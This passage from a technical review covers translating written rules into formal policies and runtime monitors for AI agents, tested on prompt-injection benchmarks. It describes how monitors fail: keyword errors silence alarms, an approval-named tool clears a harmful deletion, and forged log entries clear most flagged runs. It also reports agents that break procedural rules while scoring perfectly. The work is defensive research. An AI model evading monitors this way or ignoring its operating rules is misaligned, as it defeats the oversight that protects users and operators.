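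The ratings apply to measured effects, such as how much a checker changes the number of completed tasks, and not to theorems. Agent-C's soundness result holds for any model under its assumptions, but the measured gain in utility of a few percentage points could easily change with another model or benchmark.

The review itself has weaknesses. One person selected the studies in a ten-day search, and the team didn't register the protocol in advance or keep the individual screening records. Six of the 38 works, including well-known papers on how models reason and use tools, make no testable claim about verification. Dantas and colleagues rate 12 of the other 32 at high risk of bias.

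In September 2026, three members of Dantas's team repeated the review's search and screened the titles and abstracts of the 37 records it returned. They agreed well with one another, but only 13 of the records were among the original 38 studies. All three judged another 11 records eligible, ten of which had been available at the time of the first search. They also unanimously rejected three papers in the review on translating general requirements into temporal logic, although one of the screeners had originally selected those papers. The team disclosed all this but kept the original 38 studies unchanged.

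## Experiments on turning written rules into formal ones

Agent-C followed its formal rules in every run that ended normally, but it would have followed incorrect rules just as reliably. Companies write their rules in handbooks, procedures and prompts, and someone must translate them into a formal language before a policy engine or a monitor can enforce them. Authorization and behaviour checking both depend on this translation, and researchers increasingly use language models to do it.

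### A version of rule C that loses the payee

Rule C states that a transfer needs prior approval for the same payee. Suppose a model translates it as:

□ ∀p ( transfer(p) → ◆ ∃q approved(q) )

In words, the formula requires an approval of some payee before every transfer. A parser accepts it. It isn't contradictory, because a run without transfers satisfies it, and it isn't trivial, because a transfer before any approval violates it. If a tester tries to pay somebody without any approval, the gateway will deny the call. An engineer could also prove in Lean that the gateway blocks every call that would break the formula. But once an employee has approved Smith, the agent can pay Jones, whom nobody approved, so the proof would give the bank false assurance even though it is correct.

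Similar errors occur in practice. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into a gate for tool calls. The compiler checks each drafted rule against the tools' definitions, without using a solver or a model. These checks repaired or rejected 37% of the drafts for an airline policy and 13% for a retail policy. Some drafts referred to an argument that the tool doesn't have. Others blocked the tool needed to meet their own condition, as if rule C forbade the agent to ask for approval until it had approval.

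The finished gate stopped every attack on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. In the other three areas, at most 3.6% of attacks succeeded. One successful attack changed data because a formal condition was weaker than the written clause, much like the version of rule C without the payee. Comparing a rule with a tool's definition can't reveal such an error, since every name in the rule exists in the definition.

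### Valid formulas and correct formulas

A formula is syntactically correct if it belongs to the formal language, which a parser can decide. It is semantically correct if it holds for exactly the runs that the written rule permits. To measure this, researchers usually start from a reference formula R that they trust and test whether the model's draft D is equivalent to it. For temporal logic, a solver searches for a run that satisfies

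(D ∧ ¬R) ∨ (R ∧ ¬D)

If no such run exists, the two formulas are equivalent. If D is the faulty version of rule C and R is the correct one, the solver could return a run in which an approval for Smith is followed by a transfer to Jones. For Cedar policies, the solver searches for a request instead of a run, as in the comparison of two versions of rule A.

The two measures can differ widely. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system that translates English into LTL. Of its outputs, 93.7% were syntactically correct, and 86.2% were also neither contradictory nor trivial, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. The faulty rule C would count among the 86.2%. The general-purpose models also tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse, with at most 15.4% equivalent, but all three date from 2024.

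*LTLGuard* (2026) improves small open-weight models by restricting their output to valid grammar and supplying relevant examples, among other additions. It raised Mistral-7B's share of valid formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, and its share of correct formulas from 7.1% to 38.5%. The larger Mistral-Nemo-12B also reached 92.8% valid formulas in its best configuration, but 67.1% of its formulas were correct, so the share of valid formulas is a poor guide to how many are correct.

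Recent models do better on clearly structured sentences. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), they translated most requirements correctly within a few attempts but kept failing on some others. One of these was a rule for a calling system that only the user who started a call may talk and all others may only listen. The formulas often covered the speaker but omitted the listeners, or the reverse. Counting success over several attempts also assumes that somebody can recognize the correct translation.

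A solver can compare two formulas only if they use the same names for the same facts. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) studies translation into a logic about what groups of agents can bring about. A correct translation may use different names from the reference, and the researchers had language models judge whether the meaning was the same. They tested six judges against an audit by experts. A judge's score depends on how well the judge reads both formulas, so the score is weaker evidence than a solver's result.

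### Planetarium and newer results on planning problems

The best-known figures on the gap come from planning. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a planning problem by its objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that should hold at the end. A program called a planner then searches for actions that lead from the starting facts to the desired ones. If a user asks for block 1 on top of block 2 and the model writes the reverse, the planner can return a valid plan that stacks the blocks in the wrong order.

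Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, built a benchmark of 145,918 descriptions paired with correct PDDL. The tasks involve stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. To test whether a model's version matches the reference, their algorithm does the following:

1. It turns each version into two graphs of objects and facts, one for the start and one for the goal.
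2. It adds to each goal the facts that must hold whenever the goal is reached, so that a model isn't penalized for leaving them out.
3. It looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the graphs identical.

Zuo and colleagues prove that this test succeeds exactly when the two problems are equivalent. GPT-4o's output was parseable in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but correct in only 24.8%. The best model they tested, a version of Gemma 2 27B they trained for the task, was correct in 34.2%.

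The models often declared types for objects in domains that have no types, which is an error but not a misreading of the task. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these errors. Dantas and colleagues still cite the range from 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that specification is the field's bottleneck, but those figures are for models from 2024.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on 60 Planetarium problems in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026). The model could revise its output twice, using feedback from a parser, a planner, a plan validator and a second model call that acted as critic. Of its final versions, 26.7% were equivalent to the reference, or 41.7% when the prompt included a worked example. On AutoPlanBench, a second benchmark with the same kinds of task, the figures were 84.2% without the example and 71.4% with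 it. A benchmark's wording and conventions can evidently affect results as much as the model does, so no single percentage describes how well models translate.

Rosa and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 show the same qualitative pattern, in which the automatic checks often accept a version but its match with the reference varies more. The critic was a weak safeguard. It agreed with a manual audit on 13 of 24 outputs, but accepted 3 unfaithful versions and rejected 8 faithful ones. On another set of tasks, revision reduced the share of versions that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%.

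### AutoCedar fixes the target before writing the policy

For access rules, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, separate the question of what a rule means from the task of writing the policy. Take an extended version of rule A: "Payments agents may transfer up to $5,000 per call. Supervisors may also transfer. Nobody may pay a blocked account. Everything else is forbidden." AutoCedar would handle it as follows:

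1. A model proposes a vocabulary, such as roles, amounts and an attribute that marks blocked accounts. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects each item.
2. The model maps how the sentences combine. "Supervisors may also transfer" could add a second way to get permission, or it could let supervisors transfer under the same $5,000 limit. The map has to settle on one reading, and the reviewer checks it.
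3. The model writes each condition as a small piece of Cedar, and the reviewer sees it in plain English beside its source sentence.
4. Ordinary code combines the approved conditions into floors, which are sets of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling, outside which it must allow nothing.
5. A model writes the policy, and Cedar's solver-based analysis compares it with the floors and the ceiling.

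If supervisors have no limit, the floors and the ceiling are:

- Floor 1: payments ∧ amount ≤ 5000 ∧ ¬blocked
- Floor 2: supervisor ∧ ¬blocked
- Ceiling: Floor 1 ∨ Floor 2

The policy passes if it allows every request in both floors and none outside the ceiling. If the model leaves out the rule about blocked accounts, the solver finds a payment to a blocked account that the policy allows and the ceiling excludes. AutoCedar then sends the model a repair packet with the failed check, this request, and an instruction to tighten the policy. If the policy denies a request inside a floor, the instruction is to loosen the policy. The floors and ceiling stay fixed, so the model can't pass by weakening the check.

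The vocabulary matters as much as the conditions. In the paper's example, members of a band may download the band's new album. If the vocabulary has only a "band member" role, members of any band can download it. This error resembles the loss of the payee in rule C, and no later check can find it, because every later check uses the same vocabulary.

### How well AutoCedar's policies match the intended ones

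Vatsa and colleagues first tested only the last step, giving AutoCedar a correct vocabulary and target for each of 221 tasks. It found a passing policy for all of them, after an average of 1.67 attempts with GPT-5.5 and 2.51 with Claude Haiku 4.5. On 100 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 84 when it saw the target but had only one attempt, 94 when it received the verifier's ordinary messages, and 100 with repair packets. These results show that models can meet a formal target when given good feedback, but they don't show whether models can find the right target, since it was supplied.

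A separate test on 200 cases covered the whole translation except the vocabulary, which was given to both methods in correct form. Each case had a hidden reference policy, and the solver checked whether the generated policy allowed exactly the same requests. AutoCedar matched the reference in 178 cases (89.0%), while the same model writing the policy directly matched it in 132 (66.0%). Three of AutoCedar's runs didn't finish. In the other 19 failures, the policy passed every check, but the target it was checked against was wrong. In 17 of these, a floor included requests that the reference denies, so the policy gave too much access.

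The 89.0% may be too high for real documents. A language model wrote the prose for the 200 cases from structured specifications, and Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that this prose is more explicit than ordinary requirements.

Another test used 316 requests with known answers, derived from three sets of real requirements for course registration, conference management and health records. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of these requests, and its policies decided 268 of them correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 correctly. Most of that difference comes from the health records, where direct generation decided 51 of 189 expressible requests correctly, compared with 58 of 64 on the other two sets.

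AutoCedar guarantees that the policy meets the approved target, so the quality of that review matters most. The experiments don't yet measure human review. In a separate study, 14 participants compared excerpts from AutoCedar's policies with directly generated ones and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. But choosing the better of two policies is easier than noticing an error in a single policy.

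### From an agent's instructions to Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a method for turning an agent's system prompt, tool definitions and written policy into Cedar rules. Software derives the Cedar vocabulary from the tool definitions, and Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules. A "hard critic" uses Cedar's tools to check syntax and to find rules that conflict or have no effect. A "soft critic", consisting of two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the prose. Gemini 3 Pro revises its draft using feedback from both critics.

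MedAgentBench gives agents tasks with electronic patient records. Earlier researchers had written a safety policy of 88 rules for it and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues translated the policy automatically, then replayed recorded runs through the translated version. It blocked 30.3–57.7% of the runs on ordinary tasks, depending on the agent's tools and guardrails, and 72.0–85.7% of the runs with adversarial prompts.

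Mondl and colleagues argue that their policy blocks more because it covers more of the 88 rules, but the figures don't show how many blocks were right. The policy blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and a policy that denied every change would have scored higher. The two written rules that triggered most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. The study didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. Some of the rules came from the code of the earlier researchers' server, not from the written policy.

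Mondl and colleagues describe Cedar as "stateless by design" and say this limits its use for agents that work over several turns. One medical rule, for example, has the same form as rule C and requires an allergy check before the agent orders medication. The researchers plan to add temporal conditions and access to the agent's trajectory.

### What AWS checks and what the reader has to check

AWS offers a similar translation in its agent platform. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a customer describes a rule in English, and the authoring tool drafts Cedar policies and validates them against the tools' schema. It then uses automated reasoning to flag policies that are too permissive or too restrictive, or that contain conditions no request can satisfy.

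Vatsa and colleagues call such checks generic because the checks don't compare the draft with a separate target for each requirement. So for rule A, the bank's reader still has to answer several questions. Does the draft contain the right limit, and does the tool count in dollars or cents? Does the draft allow exactly $5,000? Does "payments" refer to the agent's role or the role of the employee it works for? Does the bank count a standing order, which may have its own tool, as a transfer? A draft can be wrong on any of these points and still pass every check that AWS lists.

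### VIGIL turns skill documents into trace formulas

Behaviour rules add the order of events and the links between them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, take their rules from skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load. One skill from the software company Databricks, for example, tells the agent to stop if its command-line program is missing or outdated. VIGIL enforces such rules in three steps:

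1. It converts the tool calls made so far into events with an action, named arguments, a status and an output. It also collects all the names and values that occur.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 translates the written rules into VIGIL's policy language, using only those names and values. Ordinary code rejects invalid statements, and VIGIL reports the rules it can't express.
3. The SMT solver Z3 checks each formula against the recorded events. If they contradict it, the solver identifies the event at fault, and the gateway can block the call.

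The language has ready-made forms for common rules, such as "never", "only after" and "must be followed by". Rule C would use the form for "only after":

```
prec( action = transfer     and payee = x,
      action = ask_approval and payee = x and output ~ "yes" )
```

The shared variable `x` ties the approval to the payee. When the agent proposes a transfer as the fourth event of a run, VIGIL expands the rule for that event into:

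transfer(e₄) → ⋁ᵢ₍ᵢ<₄₎ ( approval(eᵢ) ∧ payee(eᵢ) = payee(e₄) )

Here approval(eᵢ) means that an employee answered yes at event i, and the large "or" covers the three earlier events.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule:

| Method | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
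| Progent, which checks single calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Errors in translating the written rules caused false alarms. One rule covered bulk changes to a calendar, but the model dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the rescheduling of a single event. VIGIL also missed some violations, including steps that ran inside a script, where it couldn't observe them.

When Li and colleagues removed the VIGIL component that identifies arguments inside commands, the share of violations it found fell from 95.8% to 63.9%. Without that component, VIGIL could match only the kind of action, which is also the fault in rule C. On AgentDojo, where most violations are visible in a single call, VIGIL did no better than the model acting as judge.

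These figures measure verdicts on particular runs, not whether the formulas are right. The faulty rule C, for example, gives the correct verdict on every run in which nobody approved anything. Li and colleagues also left out runs for which the written rule was ambiguous, and ambiguous rules are probably the hardest to translate.

Drafting rules from the run's own vocabulary also exposes the model that writes the rules to text from the run, some of which an attacker may have planted. Sapien's policy generator avoids this by writing the policy before the agent reads any outside text.

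### Comparing two translations of the same rule

VIGIL uses a solver to compare a formula with a run. Another paper that Elkoussy and Perez cite, *Solver-aided verification of policy compliance in tool-augmented LLM agents*, also applies solvers to tool-use policies. *MANTRA* (2026) builds benchmarks by using a solver to compare two translations of a procedural manual. It generates a formal model of which steps depend on which and, independently, a set of checks for the agent's trajectory. An SMT solver then tests whether the two are consistent. The benchmark has 285 tasks in six domains, and the method can handle manuals of more than 50 pages.

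For rule C, the model of the procedure might require an approval for the same payee as the transfer, while the trajectory check accepts any approval. A solver could then produce a run that passes the check but isn't possible in the model, such as an approval for Smith followed by a transfer to Jones. If both translations left out the payee requirement, comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. Generating them independently makes this less likely, but an ambiguous sentence can still cause the same error in both.

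*interwhen* (2026) ties the checker more tightly to the specification. A model writes the specification from the policy, then writes the checker in Lean with a proof that it conforms to the specification. The proof rules out coding errors in the checker relative to the specification. But if the model misreads the policy when writing the specification, the error carries over to the checker, as with VeriGuard.

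### What each remedy can catch

The remedies differ most clearly in whether they would find the missing payee:

| Remedy | What it can catch | The missing payee in rule C |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and schema check | Invalid syntax, unknown tools and arguments | No |
| Generic solver checks | Contradictions, conditions that never hold | No |
| Two independent translations | Differences between two readings | Only if one of them keeps the payee |
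| Clarifying questions | Ambiguities and gaps that somebody notices | Only if a question concerns the payee |
| Generated examples | Consequences that a reader recognizes as wrong | Yes, if an example has two payees |
| Equivalence check | Every difference from a reference formula | Yes, if the reference is right |
| Human review | Anything the reviewer notices | Possibly |

There is some experimental evidence that clarifying questions improve translation. Dantas and colleagues report that resolving ambiguities with the user raised the accuracy of one translation into LTL from 44.4% to 86.11%. AutoCedar also prompts for clarification when a document doesn't state whether its list of permissions is complete. Clarifying questions are less useful when the model misinterprets a clear sentence, because there is no ambiguity to trigger a question.

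An equivalence check gives the strongest result, but it requires a correct formula, and a bank that had one wouldn't need the translation. The check is therefore mainly useful for testing translators in advance. For a new rule, a model can produce several drafts, and the same solver can search for a run that one draft allows and another forbids. An employee then decides whether the bank wants to allow that run. For rule C, the employee would see "Smith approved, Jones paid" and wouldn't have to read temporal logic. This method can't detect an error that all the drafts share.

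Human review can be applied most widely, but its success is the least certain. People in Hossain and colleagues' study approved many forbidden actions even when the display linked each action to the relevant history. AutoCedar's reviewer judges one small condition at a time, which should be easier than judging a finished policy, but nobody appears to have measured how many errors people find this way. Using a second model as the reviewer is cheaper than using a person, but the critic that Rosa and colleagues audited was wrong in almost half the cases.

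### Whether the rule is the one that was wanted

As the mistyped $500 limit showed, a solver can't compare a formula with what the bank's board had in mind. The board could write down its intention formally, but that formula might also be wrong. Even a perfect translation keeps any mistake in the original written rule.

In other cases, nobody has written the rule. Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on skills published by companies and found one from NVIDIA that set no limit on retries, and the agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. A faithful translation of the skill's text would also have lacked a limit.

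Sometimes the owner of a rule hasn't yet decided what it should mean. Rule C doesn't settle whether approval of Smith also covers a new account that Smith opens a month later. Only the bank can decide that, just as only the bank can decide whether each transfer needs a fresh approval.

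## Recorded agent runs replayed through a formal monitor

Once the bank has its formulas, a monitor can check the logs of past runs against them. The test costs little and puts no money at risk because no agent has to run.

Replay also holds the agent's behaviour fixed. If the bank is unsure whether an approval should last a day or an hour, it can check both versions of rule C against the same month of transfers, and any difference in the alarms comes from the rule. In a live experiment, the model might make different choices the second time. Most monitors can check recorded runs without changes. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) point out in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* that any runtime monitor can audit a log if a program feeds it longer and longer prefixes of the run.

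Replay can't show how an agent adapts once a monitor blocks it. If the monitor would have stopped the third call, the rest of the log no longer applies, because the run would have gone differently from that point. Agent-C, for example, has the model replace a rejected call, and logs recorded without Agent-C don't contain those replacements.

### Five rules about risky actions

Kekatos and colleagues replayed the logs of three public benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing monitor for MFOTL, which is the logic behind Dogwood's temporal conditions. The benchmarks were AgentDojo, *STAC* (2025) and R-Judge. *STAC* is a set of 483 attacks in which every call except the last is harmless on its own, and R-Judge has 571 records of agents behaving safely or unsafely.

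Each of the study's five rules requires an approval at some point before a risky type of action:

| Rule | Type of action | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | Destructive | Delete, cancel, purge |
| O2 | Removing protection | Disable, unlock |
| O3 | Financial | Transfer, pay |
| O4 | Export | Send, share, upload |
| O5 | Changing a device or setting | Set, execute, adjust |

With c as the number of the recorded run, O3 is:

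□ ∀c ( financial(c) → ◆ approved(c) )

Any approval in a run therefore covers any later payment in that run, as in the faulty translation of rule C that left out the payee.

To apply these rules, a program turns tool calls into typed events by looking for keywords in the tools' names. A `send_money` call becomes a financial event, and a call to a tool with "confirm" or "approve" in its name becomes an approval. Calls to tools whose names begin with `get_` or `read_` produce no event. For these five rules, the program drops the arguments of each call.

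Two STAC chains show the result:

| | Chain 395 | Chain 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed events | approval(395), destructive(395) | export(0) |
| Verdict | Pass | Flagged |

In chain 395, the agent calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The first two only read data, and the third counts as an approval, so the monitor allows the deletion. Every STAC chain is an attack, so this is a missed attack. The approval event comes from a word in the tool's name, and the typed events don't show whether a person agreed to the deletion.

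### What the rules flagged

The AgentDojo figures below are for runs by GPT-4o without any defence:

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC chains, at the final harmful call | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

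Detection is low on R-Judge because most of its unsafe records involve harmful text, such as false information or a breach of privacy, which rules about action types can't detect. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the 136 misses on STAC to final actions outside the five types, such as changes to a calendar. At least one miss has another cause, since chain 395 ends in a deletion, which the five types cover.

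The results vary widely between AgentDojo's four areas. In banking, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs (19 of 24), because attacks and legitimate tasks both involve moving money. In travel, they flagged only 16.5% of attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking calls.

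In 1,012 of the successful AgentDojo attacks (52.4%), a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually just one call earlier. In another 342 it fired at that call, and in 577 it never fired. On STAC, only 57 chains triggered an early alarm, since the attacks are designed to look harmless until the last call. An early alarm doesn't necessarily concern the attack. If the user has asked the agent to send an email and the attacker then gets it to transfer money, an alarm about the email counts as an early alarm for the transfer.

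### Four monitors that agree

Kekatos and colleagues checked the STAC result with four monitors. They used MonPoly and their own program, as well as DejaVu, which evaluates formulas by a different method, and VeriMon, whose algorithm has been proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. All four flagged the same 347 chains, so an error in evaluating the formulas is very unlikely.

But all four read the same typed events, so a mistake in the typing would affect them all. The researchers found one such mistake in their AgentDojo data, which VeriMon's proof could not have exposed. The keyword "ack", meant for tools that acknowledge something, also matched "slack", so 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` counted as approvals and silenced later alarms. Fixing this, along with similar errors involving tools that only read data, raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%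 and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

The researchers also labelled 54 tools by hand, and the keywords gave the right type for 47 of them. When the hand labels replaced the keywords for those 54 tools, the rules flagged 79.9% of successful AgentDojo attacks and 43.9% of harmless runs.

### Why rules about history became rules about action types

None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains an approval event. Neither do most of the others: the researchers found approvals in 6 of the 483 STAC chains and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. If approved(c) is never true, then ◆ approved(c) is false at every position, and the rule reduces to a ban:

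□ ∀c ( risky(c) → ◆ approved(c) ) becomes □ ∀c ¬risky(c)

Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. None of the three benchmarks records timestamps, so the logs can't be used to test rules with time windows.

Better software for reading the logs would not recover the missing approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent works alone, so the user never has a chance to approve a proposed action. In STAC, users send an average of 2.6 messages per chain. They clearly give permission for something in 39 chains, but they do so before the harmful call in only 3.

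The customer service benchmark τ-bench shows that the gap is specific to attack benchmarks. Its policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything, and in 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs the customer gives explicit permission before a change. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so the researchers couldn't measure detection on it. They would like a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

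### Payees, recipients and time windows

Some AgentDojo logs do contain enough history for more precise rules. For example, the approximation of rule D described earlier flags transfers to payees missing from structured account data. A similar rule for office tasks flags an email only if the recipient hasn't appeared in a structured field such as a calendar's list of participants.

| Rule, tested on its own | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
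|---|---|---|
| Banking: any financial action (O3) | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| Office tasks: any export (O4) | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| Office tasks: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

Both rules removed a larger share of the false alarms than of the detections. This comparison included few harmless runs, so Kekatos and colleagues also pooled runs from all the models in AgentDojo's records. Across 700 harmless banking runs, the payee rule removed the alarm from 75 and added none. They report this difference as highly significant, but the test adds little because adding a condition to an existing rule can only remove alarms. The useful finding is that many false alarms disappeared while most of the attacks remained flagged.

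The researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time windows. One rule allows an export 12 hours after the customer's consent but not 48 hours after. Another triggers an alarm at the third command to a device within six hours, but not when the commands are spaced further apart. MonPoly gave the right verdict each time. These tests show that MFOTL can express such rules, but they don't measure how often agents would break them.

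### Tying provenance to a lookup

Provenance recorded in a log can itself be falsified. Kekatos and colleagues therefore changed the condition for treating a payee as known:

1. The agent issues a lookup, such as a request for past transactions, and the log records it.
2. The log then records a result that answers this particular lookup.
3. If the result contains the payee, the monitor treats the payee as known.

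The revised rules no longer count a payee that appears anywhere else, even in text formatted like a tool result. Before the change, falsified log entries could clear 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged office runs. Afterwards they cleared none, and the rules still flagged the same number of attacks and harmless runs. The two versions perform identically when nobody tampers with the log, so a test must include tampering to show which one is safe. The change doesn't help if an attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup or can forge a matching lookup.

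The researchers propose three further conditions that they couldn't test because the logs lack the necessary data. A trusted contact must have been added before the session began, an approval must cover the exact payee and amount, and any new payee must have explicit confirmation.

### Twelve fields, tested on rules B to D

To make such rules testable, Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event:

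- `timestamp`, `actor` and `session_id`
- `tool`, `action`, `object` and `recipient`
- `source` and `trust_domain`
- `approval_id`
- `state_before` and `state_after`

The paper doesn't define each field, so how well the schema serves the bank depends partly on how the bank interprets it.

**Rule B** limits transfers to $5,000 within any hour. The timestamp shows which transfers fall within the hour, and `actor` lets a monitor combine an agent's sessions, so starting a new session doesn't reset the total. But the schema has no field for the amount. The bank could subtract the account balance in `state_after` from the one in `state_before`, but another payment arriving in between would distort the result. Adding a thirteenth field for the amount is simpler, and the researchers' proposal for approvals that cover an exact amount would need it too.

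**Rule C** works well with the schema. When an employee approves a payee, the approval gets an identifier k, and the transfer that relies on it carries the same identifier:

□ ∀p ∀k ( transfer(p, k) → ◆ approved(p, k) )

The bank can also require a separate approval for each transfer by forbidding two transfers with the same k. This rule catches two such transfers even if they are sent at the same moment, as long as the gateway records one request before it checks the next. The `actor` field shows whether an employee or the agent itself gave the approval, which could not be determined from the typed events for chain 395.

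**Rule D** is the hardest. The relevant fields, `source` and `trust_domain`, each hold one value per event, but a transfer has several arguments. A single value can't describe both a payee taken from the bank's records and an amount taken from a customer's message. Someone also has to fill in the fields correctly, but the host program can't observe which text the model took the account number from. The bank could use the check on lookups as an approximation, or track each value with information flow labels.

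### A log that records consent

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built logs that contain the history needed to check their rules. Their monitor, C-Trace, enforces four principles from the EU's data protection law. For example, an agent needs prior consent to send a marketing email, and it may not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for it to be erased. Only the application's own consent mechanism can add a consent event to the log, so the monitor ignores a customer's claim in the chat to have consented yesterday.

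Kahani and colleagues ran each conversation once with GPT-4o-mini, stored the model's outputs, and replayed them under different defences. Microsoft's Presidio, which detects personal data in single messages, let through nearly all violations of the consent rule, because a marketing email looks the same with or without consent. C-Trace blocked every violation, as one would expect, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the violation appeared in the log, and C-Trace checks the same log for the same violations.

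C-Trace can miss violations when the log contains errors. It relies on a program that labels each event with the types of personal data it contains. When the researchers randomly removed 10% of these labels, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the agent and the rule. With half the labels missing, up to 60% did. The researchers also wrote the four rules in MFOTL and replayed 400 traces through MonPoly, which produced the same results as C-Trace on all of them.

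### Language models as readers of logs

Some rules concern events that no keyword can identify, such as greeting a customer warmly. Alamdari and colleagues use a language model to label what happened at each step, and a formal monitor then checks the order of events. The monitor treats the rule as a formula, which it rewrites as it reads the labels to show what must still be satisfied. For example, if the rule is that every invoice must eventually be paid, the formula becomes "a payment eventually, and the original rule from here on" after an invoice arrives. Once the payment occurs, only the original rule remains.

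The researchers compared this method with language models that read the whole log and judged it directly. Small models that only labelled events, combined with the monitor, found violations at least as well as the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels for every step didn't reliably help, which suggests their main difficulty was reasoning about the order of events. The comparison favours the formal method in one respect, because the researchers determined the right answers using the same monitor with perfect labels. The larger judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and newer models may do better.

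In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) use language models both to extract the rules and to check whether runs follow them. They examined 424 recorded runs from τ²-bench. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. The most common violation in Claude's runs was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. This violation also dominated ContrAgent's results on this benchmark.

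Model judges can check rules that are hard to formalize, such as a ban on subjective comments. But they took an average of 139 seconds to check one run, and Sharma and colleagues didn't measure how much the scores would vary across repeated evaluations. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second on the STAC log, and a formal monitor always gives the same verdict on the same log.

### A temporal language for debugging agents

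Developers can also use temporal rules to find ordinary mistakes, for instance after switching an agent to a cheaper model. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) presents Oroboro, a Python package modelled on the languages that chip designers use to test circuits. Its expressions describe sequences of events:

- `a + b` means that `a` matches now and `b` at the next event.
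- `a >> b` means that if `a` matches now, `b` has to match from the next event on.
- `a | b` means that either one matches.
- `a * (n, m)` means that `a` matches between n and m times in a row.

The experiment used a demonstration system from Google with three agents, which answer questions about the weather, greet the user and say goodbye. Each tool call counts as one event. One of the three rules was:

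```
te1 = xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather
```

The first rule requires that after a transfer to the greeting agent, the next call must say hello and the one after that must return control to the weather agent. The second rule follows the same pattern for the farewell agent. The third requires that after control returns to the weather agent, the next call must fetch the weather or transfer to one of the other two agents.

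In the test conversation, the user asks for a greeting and the weather, then for the weather in New York. Ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents produced no violations. When the much smaller Llama 3.2 was used in the greeting and farewell agents, three of ten runs failed. In the failed run shown, the greeting agent said hello, then transferred control to itself instead of the weather agent. Oroboro reported two failures, one for the wrong transfer and one because no greeting followed the transfer. The user still received the correct weather for New York, so a test of the final answer alone would have missed the error.

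The experiment is small, and the conversation includes no farewell, so the clean runs provide no evidence about the farewell rule. The operators can only refer forward in time, so to check rule C, the bank would have to write its own Python function that keeps a list of approved payees and checks each transfer against it. Developers also have to define the events and write the rules by hand, which the paper describes as a potentially significant burden.

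## Deployed authorization gateways and reported incidents

Companies can now buy a policy gateway and put it in front of agents that serve customers. One well-documented example is Policy in AgentCore, part of AWS's hosted platform for agents. It uses the languages Cedar and Dogwood, but it also includes sessions, tokens and settings that the theorems about those languages don't cover.

AWS released a preview of AgentCore's policy controls in December 2025. The sample policy in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* permits a refund only if the user has the role "refund-agent" and the amount is below $200. Like the first version of rule A, it has no lower limit, so it would allow a refund of −$5,000. The full release followed on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). On 17 June, AWS added content checks, which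 it describes as a defence against planted instructions, harmful content and leaks of sensitive data (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). In August, it added temporal policies and the rate limits described in *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*.

### One transfer through the gateway

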